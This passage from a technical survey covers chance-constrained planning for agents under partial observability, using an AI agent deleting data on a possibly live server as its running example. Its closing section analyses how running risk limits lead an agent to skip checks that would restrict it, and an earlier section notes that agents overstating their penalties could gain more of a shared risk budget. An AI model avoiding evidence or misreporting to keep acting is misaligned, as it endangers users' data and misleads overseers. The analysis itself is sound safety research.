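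Ono and colleagues also planned paths across a grid with obstacles. With a budget of 10 percent, the path went through a narrow gap. With 1 or 0.1 percent it went through a wider gap, and with 0.01 percent it took a longer way round. On a second map, they compared the budget with the planned risk and with the failure rate in 10,000 simulated runs. For a budget of 10 percent, the planned risk was 8.70 percent and the failure rate was 8.05 percent. The difference between the budget and the planned risk comes mainly from jumps between policies as $\lambda$ changes, and the difference between the planned risk and the failure rate comes from Boole's inequality. For a budget of 0.1 percent, the failure rate was 0.06 percent, based on only about six failures.

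In a simulated Moon landing with a risk budget of 10 percent, the planner could also choose among flight paths. When the journey could take at most 10 days, the steepest available approach was 40 degrees and the expected drive after landing was 676.5 metres. Allowing 100 days permitted a 73-degree approach, which made the landing point more predictable and reduced the expected drive to 648.5 metres. All these results assume that the spacecraft knows its exact state at each decision, which it does not under partial observability.

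### What remains after a safe step

The methods so far divide the budget before the task begins. An agent that keeps making decisions also needs to know how much is left after each step. Simply subtracting the step's risk leaves slightly too little.

Suppose the agent has a bound $D$ on its total risk and takes a step with risk $r$. It can fail later only if it survives this step, which happens with probability $1-r$. If the later risk, given survival, is $D'$, the total is $r+(1-r)D'$. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) derives execution risk from the same recursion. Setting the total equal to $D$ and solving for $D'$ gives the exact rule:

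$$D'=\frac{D-r}{1-r}$$

If the original bound is $D=0.1$ and a step has failure probability $r=0.04$, the bound for the remaining steps is $0.06/0.96=0.0625$, whereas subtraction alone gives 0.06. The total failure probability can then reach $0.04+0.96\times0.0625=0.1$, the original bound. With subtraction alone, some of the budget is reserved for later failures in cases where the agent has already failed. Dividing by $1-r$ makes that budget available again. Ayton and Williams apply the same division to a whole history, dividing by the product of the survival probabilities of all its steps.

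The difference between the two rules grows with the number of steps. After ten steps with a risk of 0.009 each, an agent that began with a budget of 0.1 has 0.01 left by subtraction and 0.0148 by the exact rule. For a budget of 0.001, the two rules give almost the same result, and subtraction has the advantage of never overstating the remaining budget.

The exact rule also handles failures with a common cause, as long as $r$ is the chance that a step fails given that no earlier step did. Suppose an agent makes twenty deletions on one server that is probably, but not certainly, the test copy. The first deletion has a risk of 0.05 and the other nineteen have none, because if the first did no harm, the server is the test copy. The agent doesn't have to see the outcome of the first deletion, but it must compute the later risks from a belief that assumes no failure so far. Santana and colleagues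 give a systematic derivation of this calculation.

The value $D'$ limits the average later risk across the situations that may follow the step. For example, if an agent is equally likely to reach an easy situation with a later risk of 0.02 or a hard one with a later risk of 0.1, the average is 0.06, which meets a limit of 0.0625. Wang and Gros prove more generally that if a policy meets a mission's safety requirement at the start, the average probability of finishing safely never falls below that requirement, counting runs that have already failed as zero. In a single run, the probability can still fall much lower.

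### Replanning with a fresh budget

Computing a complete policy for a long task is usually too slow, so many robots use receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. The robot plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step, observes the result and plans again. If every new plan gets a fresh risk budget, the whole task can exceed its risk limit even though each plan stays within its budget.

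Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, show this with a racetrack that has two sharp curves. The car can take either curve at 70 miles per hour with no risk. Taking the first at 100 and taking the second at 90 each carry a 10 percent chance of crashing. The chance of crashing over the whole track must not exceed 0.1. The initial plan uses this whole budget on the first curve, taking it at 100 and the second at 70. If the car gets through the first curve, the planner starts again with a new budget of 0.1 and raises the second speed to 90. The total chance of crashing is then $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$. Under the exact accounting rule, the remaining bound after the first curve would be zero, so the car would have to take the second at 70.

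Even if each plan's budget is scaled to its length, the total risk can exceed the task's limit. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and a total limit of $\alpha$, and each plan covers $N$ steps with a budget of $\alpha N/T$, an average of $\alpha/T$ per step. The robot carries out only the first step of each plan before it plans again, and the plan's whole budget may go to that step. Over $T$ steps the risks can then add up to $\alpha N$, which is $N$ times the limit. For a 100-step task with a limit of 0.01 and plans of 20 steps, each plan has a budget of 0.002, and the step risks could add up to 0.2.

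Wang and Gros prevent this by comparing each new plan with the rest of the old one. The new plan's probability of finishing safely from the current state must be at least $\gamma_k$ times the old plan's, where $\gamma_k\le1$. The probability that the whole mission finishes safely is then at least the first plan's probability multiplied by all these factors. If the first plan is 95 percent safe and the mission requires 90 percent, the product of the factors may be as low as about 0.947. The agent can always satisfy the rule by keeping its old plan. On the racetrack, with a factor of 1, the agent could not change to 90 miles per hour, because the rest of the old plan has no risk.

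### Risk-Budget receding-horizon control

The remedy of Huang and colleagues is to keep one running account across all the plans. Their planner, Risk-Budget receding-horizon control, limits the probability of a collision in the first $T$ steps to

$$\rho_0+\delta T$$

where $\rho_0$ is a fixed starting budget and $\delta$ is a top-up added at every step. A designer who wants a limit for one task can set $\delta$ to zero. For a vehicle that works indefinitely, the designer can set $\rho_0$ to zero and choose a rate, such as a certain risk per million steps.

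At each step, the planner looks for an efficient plan whose estimated risk fits within the remaining budget. It takes the plan's first action and deducts two risks from the budget: the chance of a collision at the next step, and the chance of a collision during an emergency stop that begins there. The vehicle usually won't need to make the stop, but the planner deducts its risk in advance so that the vehicle can brake at once if no acceptable plan exists at the next step. While the vehicle brakes or stands still, the planner deducts nothing and the top-ups continue, so the vehicle can move off again when the budget has recovered or the traffic has cleared.

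Huang and colleagues proved in 2021 that this procedure respects the limit, provided that an acceptable plan exists at the start and the vehicle's models of its own motion and other traffic are correct. Their result is an exception, for vehicles that can always stop, to the 2022 claim in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* that no known stochastic version of model predictive control rigorously guaranteed a whole-mission limit. The proof depends on a generous definition of safety, under which a stationary vehicle never counts as having failed, even if another vehicle hits it.

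If each top-up $\delta$ is one in a million, the limit reaches 1 after about a million steps and no longer rules anything out, although it still restricts how fast the vehicle may take risks. Unused top-ups also accumulate, so a database agent on a similar scheme could sit idle for months and then spend everything it had saved on one dangerous deletion, unless the operator capped the balance.

The first simulation put a vehicle at a T-junction in a trailer yard while another vehicle turned left. The budget was 0.01 with no top-ups, and Huang and colleagues ran each planner 1,000 times.

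| Planner | Collision rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once, never replans | 0.007 | 24.68 |
| Replans with a fresh budget | 0.001 | 24.18 |
| Replans, expects the likeliest observations | 0.015 | 23.87 |
| Risk-Budget control | 0.010 | 24.02 |

Risk-Budget control used its whole allowance and had a lower cost than the two planners that had fewer collisions. The planner that expected the likeliest observations had an even lower cost but exceeded the limit by 0.005. This is weak evidence of a violation, because the excess is only slightly larger than the margin of error of 0.004. The planner with a fresh budget did not show the racetrack problem here. The junction has only one risky moment, and that planner was also very cautious because it assumed it would receive no further observations.

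In the second simulation, the vehicle turned left near two others, one of which had a 0.7 probability of turning right and a 0.3 probability of going straight. The risk budget was one in a million, which Huang and colleagues equate to about one collision per year of operation, similar to the rate for human drivers in trailer yards. Risk-Budget control had a 9.6 percent lower cost than the planner with a fresh budget. None of the planners had a collision, but 1,000 runs are far too few to check a rate that low, so the test supports the claim about cost but provides little evidence about safety.

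The team also ran the planner on a real truck of the heaviest American class, with a starting budget of 0.00001 and top-ups of 0.000001. The truck replanned twenty times a second as it turned into an aisle and avoided an oncoming vehicle. It stayed within its budget. When the other vehicle turned, the truck spent most of the risk at the turning point. All the obstacles, including the oncoming vehicle, were virtual, and the planner calculated the risk it spent from its own model. The trial therefore showed that the method runs fast enough to drive a heavy vehicle, but not how well the calculated risks match those of real traffic.

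### Sharing a budget among agents

Several agents may have to share one budget, for example when losing any of them would end the mission. Boole's inequality applies here too, so the mission stays within its limit if the agents' shares add up to no more than the total. A central planner could choose all the shares, but it would have to solve every agent's problem at once.

Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, divide the budget through a simulated market. A coordinating program sets a price $p$ for risk, and each agent $i$ chooses the share $\Delta_i$ that minimises $J_i(\Delta_i)+p\,\Delta_i$, where $J_i(\Delta_i)$ is the lowest cost it can achieve with that share. The program raises the price if the shares add up to more than the budget and lowers it if they add up to less, a process economists call tâtonnement. The price is a multiplier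 on risk like the one in the dual method, and Brent's method finds it here as well. When the agents' costs are convex, the final division minimises their total cost, and the agents need to communicate only prices and their chosen amounts of risk.

In the example, a water tanker and a reconnaissance plane, both unmanned, are sent to a forest fire with a total risk budget of 0.1 percent, the maximum allowed probability of losing either one. Both work better at low altitude, where they are also more likely to crash. The tanker received 99.2 percent of the budget in the market and used nearly all of it directly above the fire. The total cost was within 0.01 percent of a central planner's. With eight agents, the market took an average of 37.5 seconds, while the central planner took 318.5. When the program changed the price by a simple fixed rule instead of Brent's method, the market took 797.8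 seconds, so its speed depends heavily on how the program searches for the price.

The tanker received so much of the budget because the designers had penalized height a hundred times more heavily for it than for the other aircraft. The market's division of the budget is optimal only for the penalties it is given, so an agent that overstated its penalties would receive more risk than it should. This matters for any fleet that shares a budget, including one of software agents, if the agents estimate the importance of their own tasks.

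## How does an agent compute risk when it cannot see the true state?

The allocation methods above mostly treat the risk of each step as known. An agent under partial observability has to compute that risk from its belief, which will change as it makes more observations. To find the risk of a plan such as "look up the server's name, then decide", it has to consider each possible observation, work out what it would do next, and average the resulting risks.

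### The running example in numbers

The database agent starts with a probability of 0.05 that the server is live. Suppose the name lookup is right 90 percent of the time for both kinds of server. It then returns "test" with probability $0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86$ and "live" with probability 0.14. Bayes' rule gives the belief after each reading:

$$\Pr[\text{live}\mid\text{“test”}]=\frac{0.05\times0.1}{0.86}\approx0.0058\qquad\Pr[\text{live}\mid\text{“live”}]=\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.14}\approx0.32$$

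Deleting immediately has a risk of 0.05. Looking first and deleting only after a "test" reading has a risk of $0.86\times0.0058=0.005$, which is within a budget of 0.01. Even after a "live" reading, the server is more likely to be the test copy, because connections to the live database are rare.

The lookup plan uses only half the budget. The agent could use most of the rest by counting the rows in a table whenever the name reads "live", then deleting if the count indicates "test". If the row count is also right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the name's, a "test" result cancels the first reading and returns the belief to 0.05. Deleting in this case adds $0.05\times0.9\times0.1=0.0045$ to the plan's risk, for a total of 0.0095. The agent now deletes in 95 percent of runs instead of 86 percent. In some of them, the risk of deleting under its current belief is five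 times the budget, which is allowed if the bound applies only to the risk calculated at the start.

### The recursion for execution risk

Santana and colleagues derived a general way to do this calculation. Let $r(b,a)$ be the immediate risk of action $a$ at belief $b$, the total probability of the states in which the action would be a failure. If the policy $\pi$ chooses $a$ at $b$, its execution risk is

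$$er(b,\pi)=r(b,a)+\big(1-r(b,a)\big)\sum_{o}\tilde{P}(o\mid b,a)\;er(\tilde{b}_o,\pi)$$

The sum runs over the possible observations $o$, and $\tilde b_o$ is the belief after each one. The tildes mean that the agent computes both the observation probabilities and the later beliefs assuming it has not failed so far. To do this, it removes the failed states from the belief, divides the remaining probabilities by the probability of survival, and then updates for the action's effects and the observation as usual (Khonji and Khalifa, 2023, *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions*).

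Ayton and Williams point out that an agent that sees the true state can skip the first two steps because it knows whether it has failed. The database agent, however, may have destroyed live data without noticing. Suppose the live database blocks half of all delete commands at random, and the agent issues two without seeing the result of either. The first has a risk of 0.025. If it does no harm, the probability of being on the live server falls to $0.025/0.975\approx0.0256$, so the second has a risk of 0.0128. The total is $0.025+0.975\times0.0128=0.0375$. This is correct because the server is live with probability 0.05 and, if it is, at least one of the two commands gets through with probability 0.75. An agent that kept its belief at 0.05 would get 0.049.

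### RAO* and pruning

RAO*, the planner of Santana and colleagues, searches a tree that starts from the initial belief and branches on each action and then on each possible observation. For unexplored beliefs, it uses an optimistic reward estimate to direct the search towards promising policies and a lower bound $h$ on the execution risk to discard dangerous branches early.

The pruning test follows from the recursion. If the policy from some belief may have a total risk of at most $D$, its average later risk may be at most $D'=(D-r)/(1-r)$, as in the exact accounting rule. The branch after one observation can have the most risk when all the other branches are as safe as possible:

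$$er(\tilde b_o,\pi)\le\frac{1}{\tilde P(o)}\Big(D'-\sum_{o'\ne o}\tilde P(o')\,h(\tilde b_{o'})\Big)$$

The database agent can always ask a person at no risk, so $h$ is 0 everywhere. With a budget of 0.01, the limit after a "live" reading is $0.01/0.14\approx0.071$. Deleting at that point has a risk of 0.32, so the planner can discard it without examining the rest of the tree. Counting the rows first has a risk of 0.032, so the planner keeps that option.

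Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that this test is necessary but not sufficient. Under a budget of 0.007, the limits would be 0.0081 after "test" and 0.05 after "live". Deleting after "test" (risk 0.0058) and counting rows after "live" (risk 0.032) would each pass, but a policy that combines them has a risk of 0.0095, which exceeds the budget. The planner must therefore recheck the constraint after pruning, which takes extra computation.

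Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on restoring power after a network fault and on planning for autonomous science agents. Khonji and Khalifa later compared a public implementation of RAO* with their own planner, which turns the problem into a series of integer programs. In their test, a robot must cross a grid in as few steps as possible while limiting its chance of entering a dangerous square. It moves as intended with probability 0.85 and observes only the number of adjacent walls, which it counts correctly with probability 0.85. With six-step plans and a risk budget of 0.1 on a 5-by-5 grid, RAO* took 48.6 seconds to find a policy with an expected cost of 11.66. The newer planner took 10.6 seconds to find one with an expected cost of 10.86.

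RAO* had the higher cost in all 24 settings, although its designers describe its policies as optimal. The implementation could be the cause, but *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) also reports that RAO* can classify a problem as infeasible when a solution exists.

Longer plans slowed RAO* far more than a larger grid did. Enlarging the grid from 25 squares to 10,000 raised RAO*'s time only to 52.3 seconds, whereas lengthening the plan from five steps to six on the small grid raised it from 4.7 seconds to 48.6. With four actions and three observations, a six-step plan involves about 1.09 million possible histories that end in an action. RAO* also needs good estimates to search efficiently, and Ayton and Williams note that these are hard to design for an unfamiliar environment. In the worst case, it may have to examine every policy.

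### How hard is the problem?

Ordinary search solves a POMDP in polynomial time when the number of steps is fixed. Khonji and colleagues prove that adding a chance constraint makes the problem NP-hard, even with two steps and a fully visible state.

Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Suppose the agent's first step may lead to any of a hundred situations, each offering a deletion with its own reward and risk. Without a constraint, the agent can decide each case separately. Under a total risk budget, permitting the deletion in one situation leaves less of the budget for the other ninety-nine, so the agent has to choose the best set of deletions to permit.

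Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for POMDPs, with or without constraints, can guarantee even a tiny fixed fraction of the best reward over long horizons. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) recall in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* that POMDPs are undecidable over an unlimited horizon, so no algorithm can solve every case.

For a fixed horizon, Khonji and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\varepsilon$. The algorithm rounds the rewards but keeps the risks exact, so the approximate policy still meets the budget. However, the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the algorithm is useful mainly for short plans, such as those of a self-driving car that looks ahead ten seconds. *Expectation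 Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) approximates solutions to a related problem that constrains the total payoff of a run instead of the states it passes through.

Planners for larger problems usually give up some reward. Ayton and Williams's planner, Vulcan, replaces the overall risk bound with a condition it can check on each history separately. Meeting the condition everywhere guarantees the overall bound but excludes some acceptable policies. Excluding them reduced the reward by a few percent on average in small tests. In exchange, Vulcan handled a problem with about 35 trillion states in three minutes. However, it assumes that the agent can see the state, so it doesn't solve the problem RAO* was built for.

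### ConstrainedZero

ConstrainedZero, from Moss and colleagues, learns its risk estimates from simulation, so nobody has to design them for each problem. Its neural network takes a summary of the belief, such as the mean and spread of the possible positions, and outputs the expected reward, the most promising actions, and the probability of failure. To train the failure estimate, the designers label each belief in a simulated run by whether a failure occurred from that point on.

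When the agent has to act, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, simulating many possible futures from its current belief and concentrating on the promising ones. For each simulated step, it computes the immediate failure probability $p$ and takes an estimate $p'$ of the later failure probability from the network or from deeper in the tree. It combines them as

$$p+(1-p)\,p'$$

and averages the result over the simulations. A further factor can reduce the weight of later failures.

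The formula resembles the recursion for execution risk, but here $p'$ comes from an ordinary belief that does not assume survival. Moss and colleagues derive the formula by treating present and later failures as independent. For two deletions on the same doubtful server, it gives 0.0975, while the true risk is 0.05. This overestimate is cautious, but the formula can also understate risk. If exactly one of two servers is live and the agent cannot tell which, deleting from both is certain to cause a failure, yet the formula gives 0.75. In two of the three test problems, a failure can happen only at the end of a run, so the assumption probably caused little error there.

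### A threshold that moves

The search also needs a rule for which actions to allow. A fixed cutoff at the target $\Delta_0$ causes trouble when every available action has a higher estimated risk. Moss and colleagues therefore give each belief in the tree its own threshold $\Delta(b)$, which starts at $\Delta_0$ and changes after each simulated action:

$$\Delta(b)\leftarrow\Delta(b)+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}-\Delta_0)$$

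Here err is 1 if the action's estimated risk exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.01, each action above the threshold raises it by $0.99\eta$, and each action within the threshold lowers it by $0.01\eta$. The planner also keeps $\Delta(b)$ between the lowest and highest estimated risks of the actions tried, so at least one action is always allowed. When it selects an action, it uses the larger of $\Delta(b)$ and $\Delta_0$, so the limit it applies can be looser than the target but never stricter.

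The update modifies adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021 for predicting data that arrive over time. Their method widens its prediction intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success, so that the long-run share of misses approaches a chosen rate.

The table gives failure rates over 100 simulated runs for the full planner, for a version with a fixed threshold, and for the tree search without the network.

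| Problem | Target | ConstrainedZero | Fixed threshold | No network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a location | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Avoiding an aircraft | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

ConstrainedZero met the target on all three problems, as far as 100 runs can show. The version with the fixed threshold did much worse, which is surprising because its limit was never looser. This is possibly because the search gives a score of zero to every action that breaks the limit. If all the actions break it, they tie, and the search cannot separate a slightly dangerous action from a very dangerous one. The network's failure estimate also worked poorly without the search, since an agent that looked only one step ahead and relied on that estimate alone failed in 80 percent of the location runs.

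### Is a moving threshold still a safety limit?

Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold may cause deviations from the target when the planner uses approximations. They add that a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee the target either, as their results show.

They also cite a proof that the threshold converges to the target, but the update rule supports only a weaker conclusion. Ignoring the limits on the threshold's range, summing the updates shows that the share of simulated actions whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold approaches $\Delta_0$ as the number of actions grows. This does not bound the probability of a real failure. The final experiments used $\eta=0.00001$, and after $n$ updates the share may still be off by about $1/(\eta n)$, so the result is uninformative until $n$ is well above 100,000. With steps this small, the rule that keeps at least one action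 available probably matters more than the gradual adjustment. Larger steps loosened the threshold faster and led to higher rewards and riskier behaviour.

The moving threshold is therefore better understood as part of the search than as a safety limit. It makes sense for an aircraft already close to another one, which must act and should choose the least dangerous manoeuvre. The database agent can stop and ask a person, so its operator has no reason to accept a limit that rises when every other option looks bad. The operator could still use ConstrainedZero to propose an action, then require a fallback action if the proposal's estimated risk exceeds the original target.

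### Planners for continuous states

A robot's position can take infinitely many values, so its planner usually stores the belief as a sample of possible states, called particles. ConstrainedZero used 500 particles in the location problem. A sample may miss every dangerous state. For example, if both the name and the row count indicate the test copy, the database agent's probability of being on the live server is about 0.00065. 500 independent draws from that belief have a 72 percent chance of missing the live server, and the estimated risk of deleting is then zero. This error can exceed a small risk budget.

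Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) also criticise the chance constraint for averaging over future observations, because the average hides how risk is distributed among them. They propose requiring that every belief along a possible future be safe with probability at least $\delta$, except in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of futures. The earlier plan with a name lookup and a row count meets an ordinary risk budget of 0.01. But if $\delta=0.99$, it misses the safety threshold in the 9 percent of futures where the agent deletes despite a 0.05 probability that doing so is unsafe. The plan is therefore acceptable only if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.09.

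This constraint is also quicker to check. RAO* needs one belief for rewards and another that assumes survival for risk, whereas the new constraint uses the same belief for both. The planner can stop checking an action as soon as the result is certain. If it plans to examine 100 futures with $\epsilon=0.05$, the sixth violation is enough to reject the action. In simulations, the planner was much faster than a chance-constrained one and had as many collisions.

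Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) turn this into a tree search that the agent can interrupt at any time. Some rival methods meet their constraint only once the search has converged, which could take forever. The new search removes each dangerous action it finds and corrects the averages that action contributed to. Even after very few simulations, it chose much safer actions than the baseline did. The guarantee covers only the part of the tree built so far, so the search can still miss a danger outside the sampled futures.

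Other recent planners use CVaR to limit large losses. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, speed up the calculation by simulating with a simpler model of the sensors or the motion. They estimate how far the simpler model's distribution differs from the full model's, and use that estimate to derive upper and lower bounds on the full model's CVaR. If one action's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the planner can discard the first action without running the full model. In their tests, this saved considerable time with almost no loss of performance.

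However, their planner averages each step's cost over the belief before it applies CVaR, which removes the uncertainty about the hidden state. If destroying the live data has a cost of 100, the averaged cost of deleting at once is always 5, so its CVaR is 5 at every level, whereas the actual loss has a CVaR of 100 at the 1 percent level. For looking first and deleting only after "test", the CVaR at that level is 0.58 for the averaged cost and 50 for the actual loss. The CVaR of the averaged cost still ranks the two plans correctly here, but it is far too low to serve as a limit on actual losses. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR to the immediate cost instead.

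Another version reapplies CVaR at every step to the value of the remaining steps. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) gives guarantees for this approach, and its planners had lower tail risk than planners that optimise the average. But each additional step multiplies the error bound by roughly $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tail fraction. With $\alpha=0.1$, five more steps make the bound about 100,000 times looser.

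### When the model is wrong

All these methods rely on the model's probabilities, and one wrong probability can be enough to put a plan over its budget. If the agent looks up the server's name and deletes only when it reads "test", the risk is $p\times e$, where $p$ is the prior probability that the server is live and $e$ is the chance that a live server's name reads "test". With the assumed values of 0.05 and 0.1, the risk is 0.005, which is within the budget of 0.01. If $p$ is really 0.2, because staff leave connections to the live database open more often than assumed, the risk is 0.02 and the plan exceeds its budget.

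The same problem can arise even if the company tests the name lookup accurately. Suppose it checks many connections and finds that the name is right 90 percent of the time. Most of these servers hold test copies, so this figure gives little information about the live ones. The name could be wrong 40 percent of the time for live servers and about 8 percent of the time for test servers, and the overall accuracy would still be 90 percent. The plan's risk would again be 0.02. To set $e$, the company has to check the names of live servers specifically.

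Repeated observations can make an agent overconfident. If it reads the same name three times and treats the readings as independent, it will compute a probability of about 0.00007 that the server is live. But a misnamed server has the same wrong name each time, so the correct probability is still 0.0058, about 80 times higher. The agent's model may also leave out a possibility, such as a test copy that shares its storage with the live database. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so no observation can make the agent consider that possibility.

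Better planning does not remove these errors. Pariente and Indelman's bounds compare the planner's full model with one that takes less compute, but the full model may itself be wrong. Zhitnikov and Indelman similarly object that ConstrainedZero's network learns from simulations, and that nobody knows how much error comes from the difference between simulated and real data. ConstrainedZero's reported failure rates also come from simulations, so they do not measure this error.

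Doubt about the model also limits how small a budget can usefully be. If the people responsible think the model has a probability $m$ of being seriously wrong, they can only bound the chance of failure at $(1-m)\Delta+m$. With a budget of $\Delta = 0.001$ and $m = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.011. Reducing the budget to one in a million would lower it only to about 0.010, so checking the model would do more for safety than a stricter budget.

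## What should happen to the budget when the agent learns something?

New evidence changes the estimated risk of every plan the agent has left, so somebody has to decide whether the limit applies to the old estimate or the new one. Suppose the database agent has a risk budget of 0.05, equal to the prior probability that its server is live. It then finds that the server's name reads "live", which raises the probability to 0.32. Under a starting constraint, a policy's risk only has to be within budget under the agent's initial belief, so the agent may still delete. Under a running constraint, the limit applies again at every belief the agent reaches, so the agent may not delete because 0.32 exceeds the budget.

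Charnes and colleagues long ago distinguished constraints on the total probability of an event from constraints on its conditional probability, given what the decision maker has observed so far. Both kinds have a serious defect. The first, a starting constraint, can lead an agent to act against evidence it has just collected. The second, a running constraint, can make the agent prefer not to collect the evidence.

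### The rover in the cave

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first defect with a rover that has to drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has rocks with probability 0.5. Rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10, and the expected total cost may be at most 5. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor reports the terrain correctly with probability 0.8. If it reports rocks in tunnel A, the probability of rocks there rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of entering rises to 8, but the optimal policy still enters tunnel A.

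The policy meets the limit because the two reports are equally likely. The expected cost of tunnel A is only 2 after a report of clear ground, so the planner can let the expected cost after a bad report rise to 8 and still average 5. In effect, the bad report enlarges the budget. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". After a bad report, which comes in half of all runs, the rover chooses an action whose expected cost exceeds its limit, although another action would stay within it.

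The way the problem is stated causes this, so neither a better algorithm nor a ban on random choices would help. Whether the rover may enter tunnel A after a bad report depends on what it would have done after a good one, so a planner cannot solve the two situations separately. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any point the agent reaches. A rover that plans again after the bad report, still with a limit of 5, will abandon its original plan and choose tunnel B.

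Some operators might not mind this behaviour. If a company runs thousands of rovers and cares only about its total spending on wheels, an average cost of 5 per rover meets its requirement, and a starting constraint gets the most reward for that average cost. The behaviour is much harder to defend when there is only one rover, or when somebody has to explain afterwards why it drove into a tunnel it believed was rocky.

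### A limit at every belief

The remedy of Ho and colleagues is a model called the recursively constrained POMDP, which gives the agent a remaining budget after every history. If $\hat c$ is the limit at the start and $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, the remaining budget $d$ is

$$d(h_0)=\hat c,\qquad d(h_{t+1})=\frac{d(h_t)-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

Here $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of action $a_t$ under the agent's belief $b_t$ when it took the action. At every history the policy can reach, the expected future cost must be at most $d(h_t)$. The division by $\gamma$ only undoes the discounting of later costs. With a limit of 5 and $\gamma=0.95$, an action with an expected cost of 2 leaves a limit of $3/0.95\approx3.16$ for the next step. Costs keep adding up whether or not something has already gone wrong, so the formula doesn't divide by the probability of survival, as budgets for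 failure probability must.

An observation alone does not change this budget. After the report of rocks, the rover still has 5 left, but entering tunnel A would now use 8, so the rover must stay out. Later evidence does not change past charges either. If the database agent deletes data at an expected cost of 0.005 and then discovers that the data were live, the charge stays at 0.005. The account records the risks the agent took, so an operator who wants the agent to stop after an accident needs a separate rule.

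The limit still applies to an average over what the agent doesn't know. A rover that enters tunnel A after a good report has a 20 percent chance of hitting rocks. In 1996, Moshe Haviv proposed a stricter rule for agents that see the true state, requiring the limit to hold along every possible path. Ho and colleagues consider this too conservative under partial observability. Haviv's rule would forbid the database agent from deleting as long as any doubt remained.

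They prove three theorems, assuming that at least one policy meets all the limits. The first is that some deterministic policy is optimal. This can fail under a starting constraint, as with the earlier agent that met a budget of 0.01 by deleting at once with a probability of only 0.2. Under the recursive limits, that agent would be over the budget once it had drawn "delete", because deleting has an expected cost of 0.05. Every action that a random policy might pick has to meet the limits by itself, so the agent does at least as well by always taking the best of them.

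The second theorem shows that Bellman's principle holds again if the planner treats the belief and the remaining budget together as the agent's situation. A plan that is optimal at the start then remains optimal in every situation it leads to. Dynamic programming repeatedly improves its estimates of future reward by looking one step ahead. The third theorem shows that these estimates converge to the optimal reward if the planner starts by correctly identifying the situations in which some policy can still meet the limits.

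Ho and colleagues used these results to build an algorithm that returns only policies that meet every limit, but it may never finish on some problems. They compared it with a planner for starting constraints, which they ran either once or again at each step with an updated belief and remaining budget. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the remaining budget fell below zero.

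| Problem | Starting constraint, planned once | Starting constraint, replanned | Recursive limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Listening for a tiger behind a door | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| Collecting rock samples, small map | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Collecting rock samples, medium map | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
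| Collecting rock samples, large map | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Larger cave with three tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The planner in the first column roughly met the average limit it was given, and Ho and colleagues then counted how often it broke a stricter rule. The percentages therefore measure how often the two readings of the limit conflict, which is very often. Replanning usually lowered the reward and still left violations in five of the six problems.

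The recursive limits reduced the reward by amounts ranging from about 2 percent on the medium map to 39 percent on the large one. Part of that loss probably comes from slow search. When Ho and colleagues raised the cost limit to 1,000, so that it no longer restricted anything, their algorithm guaranteed a reward of 14.9 on the medium map after 300 seconds, compared with 23.9 for a planner without constraints. Their algorithm treats one belief with two different remaining budgets as two separate situations, so it has far more situations to explore.

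### When it pays not to look

In the simplified cave, the best policy under the recursive limits earns its 10 by committing to tunnel B at the start. Moving towards tunnel A first would have carried no penalty and shown the rover whether that tunnel looked rocky. But if it had looked rocky, the rover could no longer have taken the more rewarding tunnel, so the policy avoids finding out.

The database agent shows the same effect more plainly. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for deleting and nothing otherwise, under a running limit of 0.05 on the risk of the deletion. If it doesn't look at the name, its belief stays at 0.05 and it may always delete. If it looks, it may delete only after the reading "test", which it gets in 86 percent of runs. Looking lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.86, so it prefers not to look, even when the lookup itself carries no penalty. The table adds two other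 checks: an alarm that goes off for half of the live servers and never for a test server, and a check that is always right.

| Check before deciding | Runs with a deletion | Runs that destroy live data | Value of the check to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | 0 |
| Name lookup | 86% | 0.5% | −0.14 |
| One-sided alarm | 97.5% | 2.5% | −0.025 |
| Perfect check | 95% | 0% | −0.05 |

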